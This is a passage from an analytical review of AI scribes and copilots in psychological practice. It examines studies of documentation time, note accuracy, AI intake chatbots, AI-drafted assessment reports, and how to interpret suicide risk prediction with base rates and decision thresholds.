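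A psychologist who corrects drafts more carefully therefore gets a lower score. An average of 93% could mean that the drafts needed little correction, or that therapists made few of the corrections the drafts needed. Talkspace also revised its prompts during development until the average score stayed above 90%, so the later result partly reflects that tuning. Gülegen and colleagues decided against automated similarity measures for their study because two equally accurate psychiatric reports can differ considerably in wording.

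The ratings have a similar weakness. Full-time therapists gave a thumbs-up in 97.7% of their ratings (9,980 of 10,219) and contractors in 98.4%, but rating was optional and therapists rated only 6.5% of notes. Therapists gave inaccuracy as the reason for 275 of the 562 negative ratings. This count covers only the inaccuracies they noticed and chose to report, so it leaves out any missing statements they overlooked.

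Five clinicians from Talkspace's quality team also checked the tool against a rubric covering diagnosis, risk assessment, treatment goals and other standard elements, but the paper reports no scores. The researchers did not compare notes with transcripts, which stayed in an encrypted database that they never opened. McCrudden and colleagues conclude that tools like this may be useful "without compromising note quality", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

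The study also doesn't show that Smart Notes saved time, since the platform could not measure how long therapists spent on notes. Only eight survey comments mentioned saved time, while 57 asked for the tool to cover more kinds of session. Full-time therapists completed 16.5 sessions a week after the launch, up from 15.5 in the same months a year earlier, with no significant change in their working hours. The study had no comparison group without the tool, and McCrudden and colleagues acknowledge that natural growth in caseloads may explain the increase. All the authors work for Talkspace, which doesn't make the figures wrong, but the company chose to measure adoption and satisfaction.

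### Time, fatigue and attention

Better evidence on time comes from medicine. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial in NEJM AI, assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another AI scribe called Nabla, or their usual practice for two months. Relative to the control group, time in notes fell by 9.5% for Nabla users and 1.7% for DAX users, though the DAX result could easily be due to chance. A 9.5% reduction would save a psychologist who spends ten minutes on each note just under a minute. However, the physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so people who use one every time may save more.

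Both groups of users also improved somewhat on the Mini-Z, a questionnaire about burnout and working conditions scored from 10 to 50. Relative to the control group, DAX users gained 2.8 points and Nabla users gained 2.7. Task load and exhaustion fell too, though for Nabla these reductions just missed statistical significance. Physicians knew whether they had been given a scribe, which may have influenced their answers, and the researchers want larger trials to confirm the results. Users of both products said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", but, as at Talkspace, these reports depend on what clinicians noticed. The trial recorded one adverse event, which was mild.

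People may also overestimate the time they save. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of a single medical group, measured an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day in note writing, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, but most participants reported saving hours each week outside clinic time. The comparison is rough because everyone could answer the survey, while the computer logs covered only heavy users. Symptoms of burnout did not change significantly. The gap between measured and reported savings is a reason for caution about the 3.89 hours a week that psychologists reported saving in the National Register survey.

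The Norwegian study is one of the few to include psychologists. Thirteen of them and 18 physicians used Noteless for four weeks, and 25 of the 31 agreed to some extent that it reduced the time they spent on documentation. The researchers did not measure that time, and one participant found that editing the draft took longer than writing a note. Each clinician also rated one AI note, and the average was 4.3 out of 5. The notes scored lowest on thoroughness (3.9) and highest on comprehensibility (4.6), as one would expect if they read well but leave things out. The participants had volunteered for the study and worked in rehabilitation, where a consultation may have little in common with a psychotherapy session.

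About 70% of respondents agreed that the scribe helped them to be attentive. In the Dubai study, an actor who played a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder picked at her dress during the consultations. She said that psychiatrists noticed it at once when they used the scribe but took longer when they were typing. A therapist who never types during sessions has less to gain. One Norwegian clinician, however, felt that the recording made it harder to talk about difficult topics.

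*Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a moderate overall reduction in documentation workload, but the underlying studies varied widely and were generally of low quality. Ekstrom also examined six published evaluations of AI scribes in routine use. None made a structured comparison of AI and human notes to check whether the patient's story was preserved.

There does not appear to be a sound randomised trial of an AI scribe in psychotherapy. *Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions* reports a randomised trial that measured symptoms of depression and anxiety, but it tested a whole platform, so it cannot isolate the effect of drafting notes. The Psypilot papers quote a 40 to 60% cut in note-writing time, which is at least four times the cut achieved by the better-performing scribe in the trial with physicians. Until there is a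 sound trial with therapists, a clinic would do better to time its own staff for a few weeks, with and without the tool, and include the time they spend editing.

### More symptoms recorded, fewer diagnoses

A scribe might also affect what clinicians do about the symptoms they hear. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 20,302 notes from annual check-ups at two health systems in Massachusetts. About a quarter came from visits with an AI scribe. The researchers compared those visits with visits that had a human scribe, unscribed visits from the same period, and unscribed visits from the year before. They matched patients on age, sex, race and previous diagnosis of depression.

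AI-scribed notes averaged 13,629 characters, compared with 7,932 for unscribed notes from the same period. They also documented more psychiatric symptoms. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, score every note from 0 to 10 in six areas. For "negative valence", which covers states such as fear and sadness, the AI-scribed notes averaged 2.05 and the unscribed ones 1.57. Length alone doesn't explain this difference, because notes by human scribes were even longer but averaged 1.79. However, GPT-4o's scores may partly reflect the clinical vocabulary AI scribes tend to use, as in the Dubai example, and not only what patients had said.

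Clinicians nevertheless acted on depression less often when they used an AI scribe. They recorded a depression diagnosis, prescribed an antidepressant or referred the patient for mental health care in 14% of AI-scribed visits, compared with 17% of unscribed visits in the same period. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of at least one of these actions were 17% lower with an AI scribe (odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). Human scribes made no clear difference (odds ratio 0.97).

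Most of the gap comes from diagnosis codes, which clinicians entered in 9% of visits with an AI scribe and 12% of visits without one. Rates of antidepressant prescriptions (5% against 6%) and referrals (3% in both) hardly differed. The result may therefore reflect how clinicians code visits more than how they treat patients.

Castro and colleagues suggest that clinicians may become less active when software does the documentation, much as pilots lost proficiency after autopilot was introduced, but their study cannot establish this. The health systems introduced AI scribes unevenly, and the researchers had no data on individual clinicians, so they could not rule out that early adopters already diagnosed depression less often. The patients also differed. Even after matching, 17% of the AI group had a depression code from the previous two years, compared with 20% of the unscribed group. The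 analysis adjusted for earlier diagnoses but could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

It is also unclear whether fewer interventions meant worse care. The patients' average PHQ-9 score was 1.2 out of 27, and only 5% scored 10 or more, a common cut-off for further assessment, so most probably needed no treatment for depression. The clinicians were family doctors doing annual check-ups, and a psychologist whose client has come about depression is much less likely to overlook it. She might still treat a symptom as dealt with because it already appears in a tidy draft, a possibility that should be studied separately.

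### Writing the note as part of the thinking

Lazarus has a related objection about therapy notes. To write one, the therapist has to go back over the session and work out what was important, what changed and what remains unresolved, and she may never do this if she only corrects a draft. Ekstrom likewise describes documentation as the point where a clinician's observations turn into an assessment. If they are right, some of the time a scribe saves is time the psychologist would have spent understanding her client.

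The objection is serious, particularly for trainees, who learn to formulate cases partly by writing them up. But the comparison is with note writing at its best. A psychologist who types six notes from a template at nine in the evening may not reflect much either. Neither author has direct evidence that therapists who use scribes understand their clients less well. Ekstrom proposes following trainees for several years in programmes with and without scribes, and occasionally testing their reasoning with the AI switched off.

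The psychologist can do her thinking before she opens the draft, an order the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy recommends for AI in general. For a session note, she could write down a few lines as soon as the client leaves. After the teacher's session they might read: "Off sertraline, GP doesn't know. Not waking up: ask again. Afraid of feeling nothing at the funeral." These lines give her a checklist written before the software's wording could influence her, and when she opens the draft, she can see that none of them are in it. In the United States, she could put her more speculative thoughts in separately kept psychotherapy notes.

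Writing her own lines first may take a psychologist longer than the scribe saves her. The trial with physicians would suggest a saving of one minute on a ten-minute note, so if she spends three minutes on her own lines, she finishes two minutes later than she would have without the scribe.

One way around this is to draft the note from the therapist's own lines. *Training artificial intelligence therapists* (Anderson, 2025) is a psychologist's account of a tool in her records system that works this way. The therapist writes two or three sentences about the session and fills in fields for mental status, risk, symptoms and techniques, and the software expands them into a full progress note. Because the therapist supplies the content, the tool doesn't need a recording, which avoids most of the problems with transcripts. But if she forgets to mention the antidepressant, the software can't recover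 it from another source. She also still has to check that the software hasn't added anything of its own when expanding what she wrote.

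## Combining records, questionnaires and interviews into an assessment

A session note is based mainly on the conversation. An assessment also draws on referral letters, old records and questionnaires, which often disagree. A copilot can organize all these sources into one structured summary within minutes. The psychologist then has to judge which disagreements matter, which she can only do if the summary still contains them.

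### From raw material to a summary

Questionnaires are the easiest input because ordinary code can score them by fixed rules. Each PHQ-9 answer is worth 0 to 3 points, and the same answers always produce the same total. A language model can make arithmetic mistakes, so developers have no good reason to use one for scoring.

Extracting facts from old records is harder. The model has to read letters and notes and copy facts into fields such as medication, past treatment and self-harm. "No overdose since 2016" implies an earlier overdose, while "mother took an overdose" describes someone else's. A letter from 2024 may repeat a list of medicines from 2019. Each entry therefore needs its source document, date and original wording beside it. PsychAssist's *A Complete Psychological Assessment Report, Fully Sourced* presents an invented report on a nine-year-old with reading difficulties, in which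 readers can click on any of 38 clinical statements to see the test, note or observation behind it. This is a vendor's demonstration, so it illustrates a good format but doesn't show how often the software gets the facts right.

Language models can summarise interviews quite accurately, but they sometimes add false details. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, two experts checked a random tenth of the summaries that Meta's Llama 3.3 had written from interview transcripts. Of these, 93.3% represented the transcript fully, and none left out a safety concern. But 2.7% contained an invented detail that affected the symptom score, usually that a symptom was distressing or disrupted daily life. The model had taken these details from the scoring guidance and attributed them to the person. When a summary reads like a diagnostic manual, the psychologist should check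 what the client said.

Models can also rate symptoms one by one. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* gave ten models the transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews and asked them to rate 100 standard items. 108 early-career clinicians rated the full video recordings, and an expert panel set the correct answers. The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, got 72% right, which placed them at the 64th percentile of the clinicians. GPT-5.1 got 81% right on the depression interview, where clinicians averaged 79%, but only 60% on the schizophrenia interview, where clinicians averaged 58%.

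When clinicians made mistakes, they tended to infer symptoms that were not there, while the models more often marked an item "not assessable" even when the transcript contained enough information. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, however, two of three models overestimated patients' symptoms. The direction of the error depends on the model and the task, and a vendor may change the model in an update, so a psychologist can't correct for it by assuming that AI always overstates or always understates symptoms.

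### Looking up guidelines

To draft a formulation or answer a question about treatment, a copilot needs knowledge from outside the client's file. A language model has learned a good deal from its training, but no one can trace a particular sentence back to where it came from. Retrieval-augmented generation deals with this by finding relevant documents first and having the model write from them. It usually works like this:

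1. The developer cuts guidelines and other documents into short passages. A program turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Passages with similar meanings get nearby positions, even if they use different words.
2. When the psychologist asks a question, the program turns it into a vector too, sometimes together with details of the case.
3. The software compares this vector with those of the passages, often by the angle between them, and picks the closest few. With only two numbers per vector, a question at (3, 1) would have a similarity of 0.99 to a passage at (2, 1) and 0.32 to one at (0, 2), where 1 means the same direction.
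4. The software gives the chosen passages to the language model along with the question. The model drafts an answer from them and cites the passages it used.

Psypilot, the platform described earlier, uses details of the current case to search its database. According to *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit*, the database may include clinicians' session notes or transcripts as well as guidelines. A colleague's note is much weaker support for a treatment than a guideline, so the psychologist needs to see which one a reference leads to.

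Even a real reference may not support the sentence it follows. The search finds passages on a similar subject, so it may return one about adults with depression when the client is an adolescent, or one recommending a treatment when the relevant passage warns against it. If the developer has split a guideline in the wrong place, the passage may contain the rule but not the exception in the next paragraph. The passage may also come from an edition that has since been replaced.

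Even when the model has the right passage, it can add a claim that isn't there. Suppose the guideline advises clinicians to consider cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for adults with moderate depression. The draft reads, "CBT is recommended for moderate depression and reduces the risk of a further overdose", and cites the guideline at the end. Only the first half of that sentence is in the source. The psychologist can only discover this by opening the passage and looking for the claim, which she is unlikely to do if the link opens the whole 200-page guideline at page one.

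The invented symptoms in the psychosis study also suggest putting general guidance and facts about the client in separate fields, which makes it easier to notice when a sentence has moved from one to the other.

### When the sources disagree

Another invented client is a 41-year-old electrician whose doctor refers him for low mood. On 3 March he completes the PHQ-9 at home. He scores 14, at the top of the "moderate" band, and answers 0 to the last question, about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting himself. At the interview a week later he says, "I go to bed hoping I won't wake up." A hospital letter from 2015, deep in his medical record, mentions an overdose.

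A poor copilot might summarise this as follows:

> Moderate depression (PHQ-9: 14). Some history of self-harm. No current suicidal ideation reported. Overall risk: low to moderate.

The summary relies only on the questionnaire for his current thoughts and omits what he said a week later, which hides the conflict between them. "Some history of self-harm" does not show that he took an overdose, and "low to moderate" sounds like the result of a calculation, although no tested prediction model produced it. The psychologist has no reason to reopen the record, because nothing in the summary looks wrong.

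A better summary keeps the pieces apart:

| Finding | Source and date | Still to clarify |
|---|---|---|
| Total score 14 out of 27 | PHQ-9, completed at home, 3 March 2026 | Even a 1 on the last question would have moved him into the "moderately severe" band |
| No thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks | PHQ-9, last question, 3 March 2026 | **Conflicts with the interview** |
| "I go to bed hoping I won't wake up" | Interview transcript, minute 31, 10 March 2026 | How often, since when, and whether he has any intention or plan |
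| Overdose, one night in hospital | Hospital letter, 14 June 2015 | What he intended and what led to it; he did not mention it at interview |
| Current risk | *Psychologist to complete* | |

The conflict has several possible explanations. He may have got worse during the week. He may have thought the question was only about killing himself, or worried about who would read his answer. Software can't tell from the documents which explanation is right, but the psychologist can ask him. Deciding how his answer should affect her plan takes more than a summary.

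Averaging can also hide such conflicts when researchers evaluate AI interviewers. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) includes a 14-item scale for rating AI interviews. One item asks whether the AI accurately identified explicit or implicit signs of self-harm, suicidal thoughts or harm to others. Because the overall score is an average, an interviewer could get the lowest mark on this item, full marks on the rest, and still score more than 90% of the maximum. The scale also gives a separate score for each area, and clinics should look at those scores instead.

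The copilot should leave some fields empty for the psychologist to fill in. They include the client's current risk, the diagnosis, the final formulation and her explanation of any conflict between sources. They also include anything she observed that a transcript can't contain, such as slowed movements or the smell of alcohol. A copilot can suggest a formulation, for instance that the electrician's divorce set off his depression and that drinking keeps it going, but she still has to test both guesses with him. If the software has already filled in "risk: low", she can leave it there without forming her own view, which an empty field would require her to do.

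### Writing the report

A full assessment report takes hours to write, so it is a tempting task to hand to a copilot. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lockwood, Farmer and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4 could do it alone. They asked 249 licensed US psychologists to rate reports based on mock data about clients with ADHD, intellectual disability, depression or anxiety. NovoPsych's *Are AI Psychological and Psychiatric Reports Accurate?*, written by the co-founder of a company that sells AI report-writing software, adds that the clients were children and that each psychologist rated one human report and one AI report without knowing which was which. The human writers and GPT-4 had received the same test data and instructions.

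| | Human reports | GPT-4 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Average writing time | 2.5 hours | 91.5 seconds |
| Summary rated average or better | 65% | 52% |
| Recommendations rated average or better | 55% | 73% |
| Psychologists comfortable signing | 49.6% | 43.1% |
| Preferred in a direct choice | 49% | 36% |

No clinician edited the AI reports before the psychologists rated them, so the study compares finished human work with raw drafts. This comparison underrates the software as a copilot. It also overstates the time saved, because the 91.5 seconds do not include reading, checking or correcting the draft. If a psychologist needed an hour for that work, she would still save almost an hour and a half, but no one measured how long it takes.

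The human reports had a small advantage in overall quality, style, organisation and willingness to sign. The p values were between 0.026 and 0.042, which is weak evidence in a study that made at least seven comparisons. The evidence that the psychologists preferred GPT-4's recommendations is much stronger (p < 0.001). The six qualities they rated did not include factual accuracy, so a clear, well-organised report could score highly even with a wrong test result in it. The children were also fictional, so the psychologists could judge whether a recommendation sounded sensible, but not whether a particular child's school could carry it out.

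The GPT-4 version in the study dates from November 2023, and newer models may well write better summaries. No published study yet seems to compare reports that clinicians have edited from AI drafts with reports they have written unaided. NovoPsych acknowledges this gap and says its own team is working on such a study. It still concludes, partly from research on other kinds of document, that edited AI reports are probably at least as good as unassisted ones. That is plausible, but the company has an interest in that conclusion.

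Psychologists who use AI for reports mostly give it smaller tasks than writing the whole report. Farmer and colleagues surveyed 100 US school psychologists who used AI at work, 45 of them for report writing. *AI in psychoeducational assessment* (2026), a blog post by Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care that reproduces the abstract, reports that 69% of the report writers used AI to rewrite sections for clarity and 67% to generate recommendations. None relied on it for a whole report. The report writers estimated that AI saved them 6.3 hours a week, about twice as much as it saved colleagues who used it for other tasks. Of all users, 94% said they edited the output, though this figure doesn't show how thoroughly. The post adds that some entered information that could identify students, probably in breach of US education privacy law, and that some used AI to help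 decide on diagnoses or eligibility for support.

Automated reports have long had the problem that vague statements are easy to believe. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer told his students he was giving them individual personality profiles, but gave them all the same text. On average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Later researchers found that people also readily accept generic statements in computer-written reports of personality tests. For example, "She is hard on herself and finds it difficult to relax" fits a large share of the people who come to therapy. A psychologist can test such a sentence by asking whether it would fit her previous client equally well. If so, she should add something specific to this client or delete the sentence.

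### When AI conducts the intake

Some systems collect the information themselves before a clinician meets the client. *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* (Sikström, Boehme and colleagues, 2025) tested an interviewer built on GPT-4. The researchers recruited 303 people online, 248 of whom said a clinician had diagnosed them with a mental health condition. The AI began with open questions, formed a hypothesis about the person's diagnosis, and went through the criteria in DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, one at a time. Afterwards, it estimated the likelihood of each of nine disorders. The researchers counted an estimate of 50% or more as positive and compared the results with those of standard questionnaires.

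For several conditions, the interview matched people's reported diagnoses better than the questionnaires did. It identified 90% of those who reported an autism diagnosis, compared with 54% for the questionnaire. For depression, it identified 74%, compared with 66% for the PHQ-9 with a cut-off of 10. But the interview's specificity for depression was only 45%, so it also gave a positive result to more than half of the people who reported no depression diagnosis. The PHQ-9's specificity was similarly low, at 43%.

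Some of the paper's statistics are inconsistent. It reports a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.54 between the interview and reported diagnoses of depression. With a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 45%, kappa can't be much higher than 0.2, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or mislabelled. The text also contradicts the table on which differences between the interview and the questionnaires are statistically significant.

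The comparison may also favour the interview. Someone whose depression has responded to treatment can still report an ongoing diagnosis but score low on a questionnaire about the past two weeks. She can mention her history in an interview, though. Sikström and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have told the AI their diagnosis, and they recommend comparing the AI with clinicians' diagnostic interviews conducted at the same time.

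The interview also seems to have missed some conditions that occur together. Its estimates for depression and anxiety correlated at only 0.23, compared with 0.44 for the reported diagnoses. The questionnaires' correlation was too high, at 0.79. Sikström and colleagues regard the interview's low correlation as a strength, but they also suggest that the AI may overlook a second disorder when another dominates the conversation. That seems likely for an interviewer that picks one hypothesis and then tries to confirm it. A psychologist receiving the results should therefore ask about conditions the AI never explored.

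Between 54% and 72% of participants rated the interview as very or extremely empathic, relevant, understanding or supportive, depending on the quality rated. No psychologist used the results to treat anyone, and others need Sikström's permission to use the interview, so an independent test in a clinic would be valuable.

Limbic Access is a chatbot on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies services, which treat anxiety and depression in England. It checks whether a person is eligible, collects contact details, and then offers the PHQ-9, the GAD-7, further screening questions and space to describe the problem. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* explains that the software infers the most likely diagnoses to guide its questions and sends a structured report to the clinical team. If someone reports an acute risk, such as an intention to kill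 themselves, the chatbot directs them to emergency services and alerts the clinic. About 40% of Talking Therapies services use it, at a cost of £4.20 to £6.59 per referral, according to *Information about the technologies* from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies.

Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, studied 64,862 patients at nine services run by Everyturn Mental Health. A third had used the chatbot Limbic Access, and the rest had come by other routes, such as telephone, web form or a doctor's referral. The researchers, some of whom developed and sell the chatbot, report that its users had assessments that were 12.7 minutes shorter, waited less time, dropped out less, changed treatment level less often and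 recovered more often.

The study is very large and measures outcomes a clinic would want to improve, but patients were not randomly assigned to the chatbot. The researchers had no demographic data on the comparison group, so they couldn't adjust for differences in age or education. They adjusted for severity, but measured it by the level of treatment each patient was allocated, which the chatbot's report may have influenced.

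The way Everyturn used the chatbot may also explain some of the improvement. Everyturn let chatbot users book their own assessments, which could shorten waiting times without any AI. It also used their questionnaire scores to give people with milder problems shorter appointments, so some of the 12.7 minutes may come from how staff scheduled appointments.

Rollwage and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the information clinicians received in advance. As evidence, they compare 20,860 chatbot users who gave full clinical details with 686 who gave only the minimum. But people who skip optional questions may be less committed to therapy, which could affect whether they drop out or recover. If advance information is what helps, an ordinary online form with the same questionnaires might achieve much of the same result, but the study did not compare the chatbot with one.

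NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) allows NHS services to use Limbic Access and a similar product from Wysa for people aged 16 and over while more evidence is collected. NICE's *Committee discussion* considers them low-risk because a clinician still carries out the assessment, but notes that most of the evidence came from the companies or from authors affiliated with them. Its experts were also concerned that the algorithms might present information selectively and lead clinicians towards the wrong diagnosis. They want studies that compare the resulting diagnoses with a recognised reference assessment. They expected clinicians to use any time saved for better conversations rather than shorter appointments, which is hard to reconcile with how Everyturn scheduled its appointments.

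### Clients and tests that software may misread

A correctly calculated score can still be misleading if the test doesn't suit the client. Someone having chemotherapy may score high on the PHQ-9 because the cancer or its treatment causes tiredness, poor sleep and loss of appetite. A cognitive test with norms from native speakers may underestimate the ability of someone who takes it in a second language. The copilot will score both tests anyway, so its summary should state the test version, the language and the comparison group, and the psychologist has to decide whether they suit this client.

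Language models can also introduce errors. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) concludes that they can support structured assessment with moderate validity, but that their results can change with the wording of the prompt or from one occasion to another, and that cultural bias remains a problem. NICE warns that chatbots may misunderstand people with English as an additional language, and that people experiencing domestic violence may avoid digital services because they worry about confidentiality. But it also cites a study in which Limbic Access increased referrals from ethnic minorities and people with diverse gender identities. A chatbot could bring more people from these groups into a service and still describe their problems less accurately, so clinics need to check both referrals and accuracy.

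Clinicians who know about a client's trauma can overlook another disorder, a bias called diagnostic overshadowing. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* (Wislocki, Sami and colleagues, 2025) studied this bias using written case descriptions. The AI models showed it, but generally less than the mental health professionals did. A copilot that prompts the psychologist to consider other explanations for the symptoms might therefore be useful, particularly if she has already written down her own view.

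Psychologists also have to protect the tests themselves. Many cognitive tests work only if clients haven't seen the questions before, so publishers restrict access to the tests. A psychologist who uploads a completed answer booklet to a general-purpose chatbot discloses the questions along with the client's data. For most reports, she can enter the scores and her own observations instead.

Clients can also use AI to prepare for an assessment. *ChatGPT helps students feign ADHD* describes an experiment in which researchers used ChatGPT to produce a short information sheet on how to fake ADHD. They randomly assigned 110 students to take a clinical assessment normally, to fake ADHD with information about its symptoms, or to fake it with the AI-generated sheet. They concluded that the AI-generated sheet helped students fake the condition. A copilot can turn rehearsed answers into a consistent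 and convincing report, so the psychologist needs evidence the client can't easily rehearse, such as old school reports, a parent's account and tests designed to detect poor effort.

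## Turning a prediction into a decision

An assessment describes how a client is now. To choose what to do, the psychologist also needs some idea of what will happen next, and many copilots offer one as a risk score or forecast. In the usual account, the psychologist uses the copilot's prediction to make the decision. Most prediction models estimate what will happen to a client if her care resembles the care similar clients received in the past. That covers one option at most, so these models can't do what is needed when *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist’s toolkit* goes further and claims that AI helps psychologists see "what might happen under different options".

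### What a decision needs

Suppose the teacher from the earlier examples is off track in week six, and her psychologist is deciding whether to keep weekly sessions or move to two a week. The figures in the table are invented.

| Option | Recovers within six months | Leaves therapy early | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session a week | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Two sessions a week | 55% | 25% | 20% |

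Choosing between the options also requires judging how bad it would be to leave early compared with how good it would be to recover. If recovery counts as 100 points and leaving early as minus 50, weekly sessions score 45 − 5 = 40 and twice-weekly sessions score 55 − 12.5 = 42.5. If leaving early counts as minus 100, weekly sessions score higher, with 35 against 30.

The values in this sum should come mainly from the client, though nobody needs to do the sum with the client in the room. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* observes that most algorithms recommend the treatment that maximises life expectancy, while a patient may prefer the one that minimises pain. In therapy, a program might rank treatments by the expected fall in PHQ-9 score, while the teacher cares more about being back in her classroom by September. She may also reject a second weekly session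 for a reason that her questionnaire scores don't record, which is that she would have to explain to her head teacher why she leaves early on Thursdays.

A typical risk score therefore supplies only a small part of what she and her psychologist need in order to decide.

### What a flag means when the outcome is rare

Suicide risk is the clearest example of how little a psychologist can decide from a prediction alone. In a hypothetical service with 10,000 clients, 50 will attempt suicide in the next year. The service's copilot flags 80% of the clients who will make an attempt (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

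| | Will attempt suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 995 | 1,035 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,955 | 8,965 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,035 flagged clients, 40 will attempt suicide, so the positive predictive value (the share of flagged clients who go on to have the outcome) is 3.9%. A flag raises a client's estimated risk nearly eightfold from the base rate of 0.5%, but 96 of every 100 flagged clients will not attempt suicide. A vendor could also truthfully advertise that 99.9% of unflagged clients make no attempt, but the figure for all clients is 99.5%.

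The likelihood ratio gives the same result. It is the sensitivity divided by the share of people without the outcome who are flagged, here 0.80/0.10 = 8. Before the flag, the odds of an attempt are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. The flag multiplies them by 8, giving 8 to 199, or a probability of 3.9%. The same calculation works for groups with other base rates, and Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) did it for several populations in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. With a likelihood ratio of 8, the positive predictive value is 0.08% for suicide in the general population, where the base rate is 0.01% a year, and 60% for repeated self-harm among people discharged from hospital after harming themselves, where the base rate is 16%.

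Some developers test their models on a sample in which half the people have had the outcome. The model above would have a positive predictive value of 89% in such a sample. A psychologist who reads that figure in a brochure needs to ask how common the outcome was in the sample and how common it is among her own clients. She should also ask what time period the prediction covers. Spittal and colleagues give a base rate for self-harm of 6.5% in the year after discharge from a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% in the first four weeks, when a warning would be most useful. With a likelihood ratio of 8, the predictive value is 36% for the year but only about 15% for the first four weeks.

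The invented model is also more sensitive than most real ones. Spittal and colleagues combined 53 studies containing 35 million records. In the cohort studies, which follow a whole group forward through its records, average sensitivity was 45% to 46%, with specificity of 93% to 95%. A model with 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity would miss more than half of the 50 clients in the example, and its positive predictive value would still be about 4%. Case-control studies, which select people with and without the outcome, reported 82% sensitivity for self-harm, but this design tends to overestimate accuracy. The reviewers judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

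The reviewers concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or deciding who gets treatment, and are no better than older risk scales. The Psypilot article nevertheless cites this review, under a different title, to support its statement that AI tools are "generally accurate" at detecting mental health conditions and predicting their risk.

### The threshold depends on the action

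Whether a positive predictive value as low as 3.9% is useful depends on what the psychologist would do about a flag. A phone call takes little effort and may help, whereas compulsory admission takes away a person's liberty, and perhaps their job and their trust in services.

The decision threshold is the probability above which acting should do more good than harm. Let *p* be the probability that the client will attempt suicide. Let *B* be the benefit of acting if she would otherwise make an attempt, and *H* the harm of acting if she would not. Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

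*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Suppose the benefit of a supportive call to someone who would otherwise make an attempt is 50 times the harm of an unnecessary call. The ratio of harm to benefit is 1:50, so the risk threshold for calling is 1/51, or about 2%. If the ratio for compulsory admission is 1:4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. An estimated risk of 3.9% therefore justifies the call but not the admission. Two psychologists could accept the same risk estimate and still take different actions.

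*B* has to reflect how well the action works. If a call prevents one attempt in ten, *B* is about a tenth of the value of preventing an attempt. If it prevents none and does no other good, *B* is zero and the threshold rises to 100%, so no risk score could justify the call.

Researchers sometimes set two thresholds for one prediction. *Predicting treatment resistance from first-episode psychosis using routinely collected clinical information* estimates the chance that a patient's psychosis will not respond to standard drugs. The researchers chose a threshold of 50% for starting clozapine, a drug with rare but serious risks, and 10% for close monitoring. By the formula above, those thresholds imply harm-to-benefit ratios of 1:1 and 1:9. Other clinicians might choose different ratios, but they can see where they disagree.

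To judge a model across a whole service, researchers use net benefit, which is the number of true cases the model finds minus the number of false alarms multiplied by the harm-to-benefit ratio. For supportive calls in the example, this gives 40 − 995 × 1/50, or about 20, which is as good as finding 20 of the 50 clients without any false alarms. Calling all 10,000 clients would give 50 − 9,950 × 1/50 = −149. On these values, calling everyone would do more harm than good, but calling only the clients the model flags is worthwhile. Admitting everyone it flags would give about −209. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a study of US veterans, argues that net benefit should decide whether a suicide model is useful, and that a model should not be dismissed because its positive predictive value is low.

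Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, make a similar case, noting that the right threshold varies with the patient as well as the action. For instance, a psychologist might accept a higher risk before referring someone who lives with a supportive family. They cite an economic study by Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, which estimated how accurate a model would have to be to justify its cost in American primary care. At a specificity of 95%, the positive predictive value for suicide attempts needed to reach only 0.8% for a programme of safety planning and phone calls, and 1.7% for cognitive behavioural therapy.

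Spittal and colleagues are not persuaded by this kind of result, because a programme can be cost-effective and still miss most of the people who will harm themselves, some of whom would have benefited from the treatment. They would rather offer everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm a proper assessment of their needs, help with the risk factors that can change, and effective aftercare.

Both positions are reasonable if the model is used only to add care. A flag could prompt an extra call to someone who would otherwise not get one. But the absence of a flag is a poor reason to shorten an assessment or refuse treatment, since many of the people the psychologist most needs to see would not be flagged. Fazel has a stake in the argument because he helped develop OxSATS, a calculator for suicide risk after self-harm that his article defends. But he and Seyedsalehi acknowledge that they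 know of no study of what happens to patients when clinicians use any suicide model. The next section covers trials of predictive tools for other outcomes.

### Whether the probability is right

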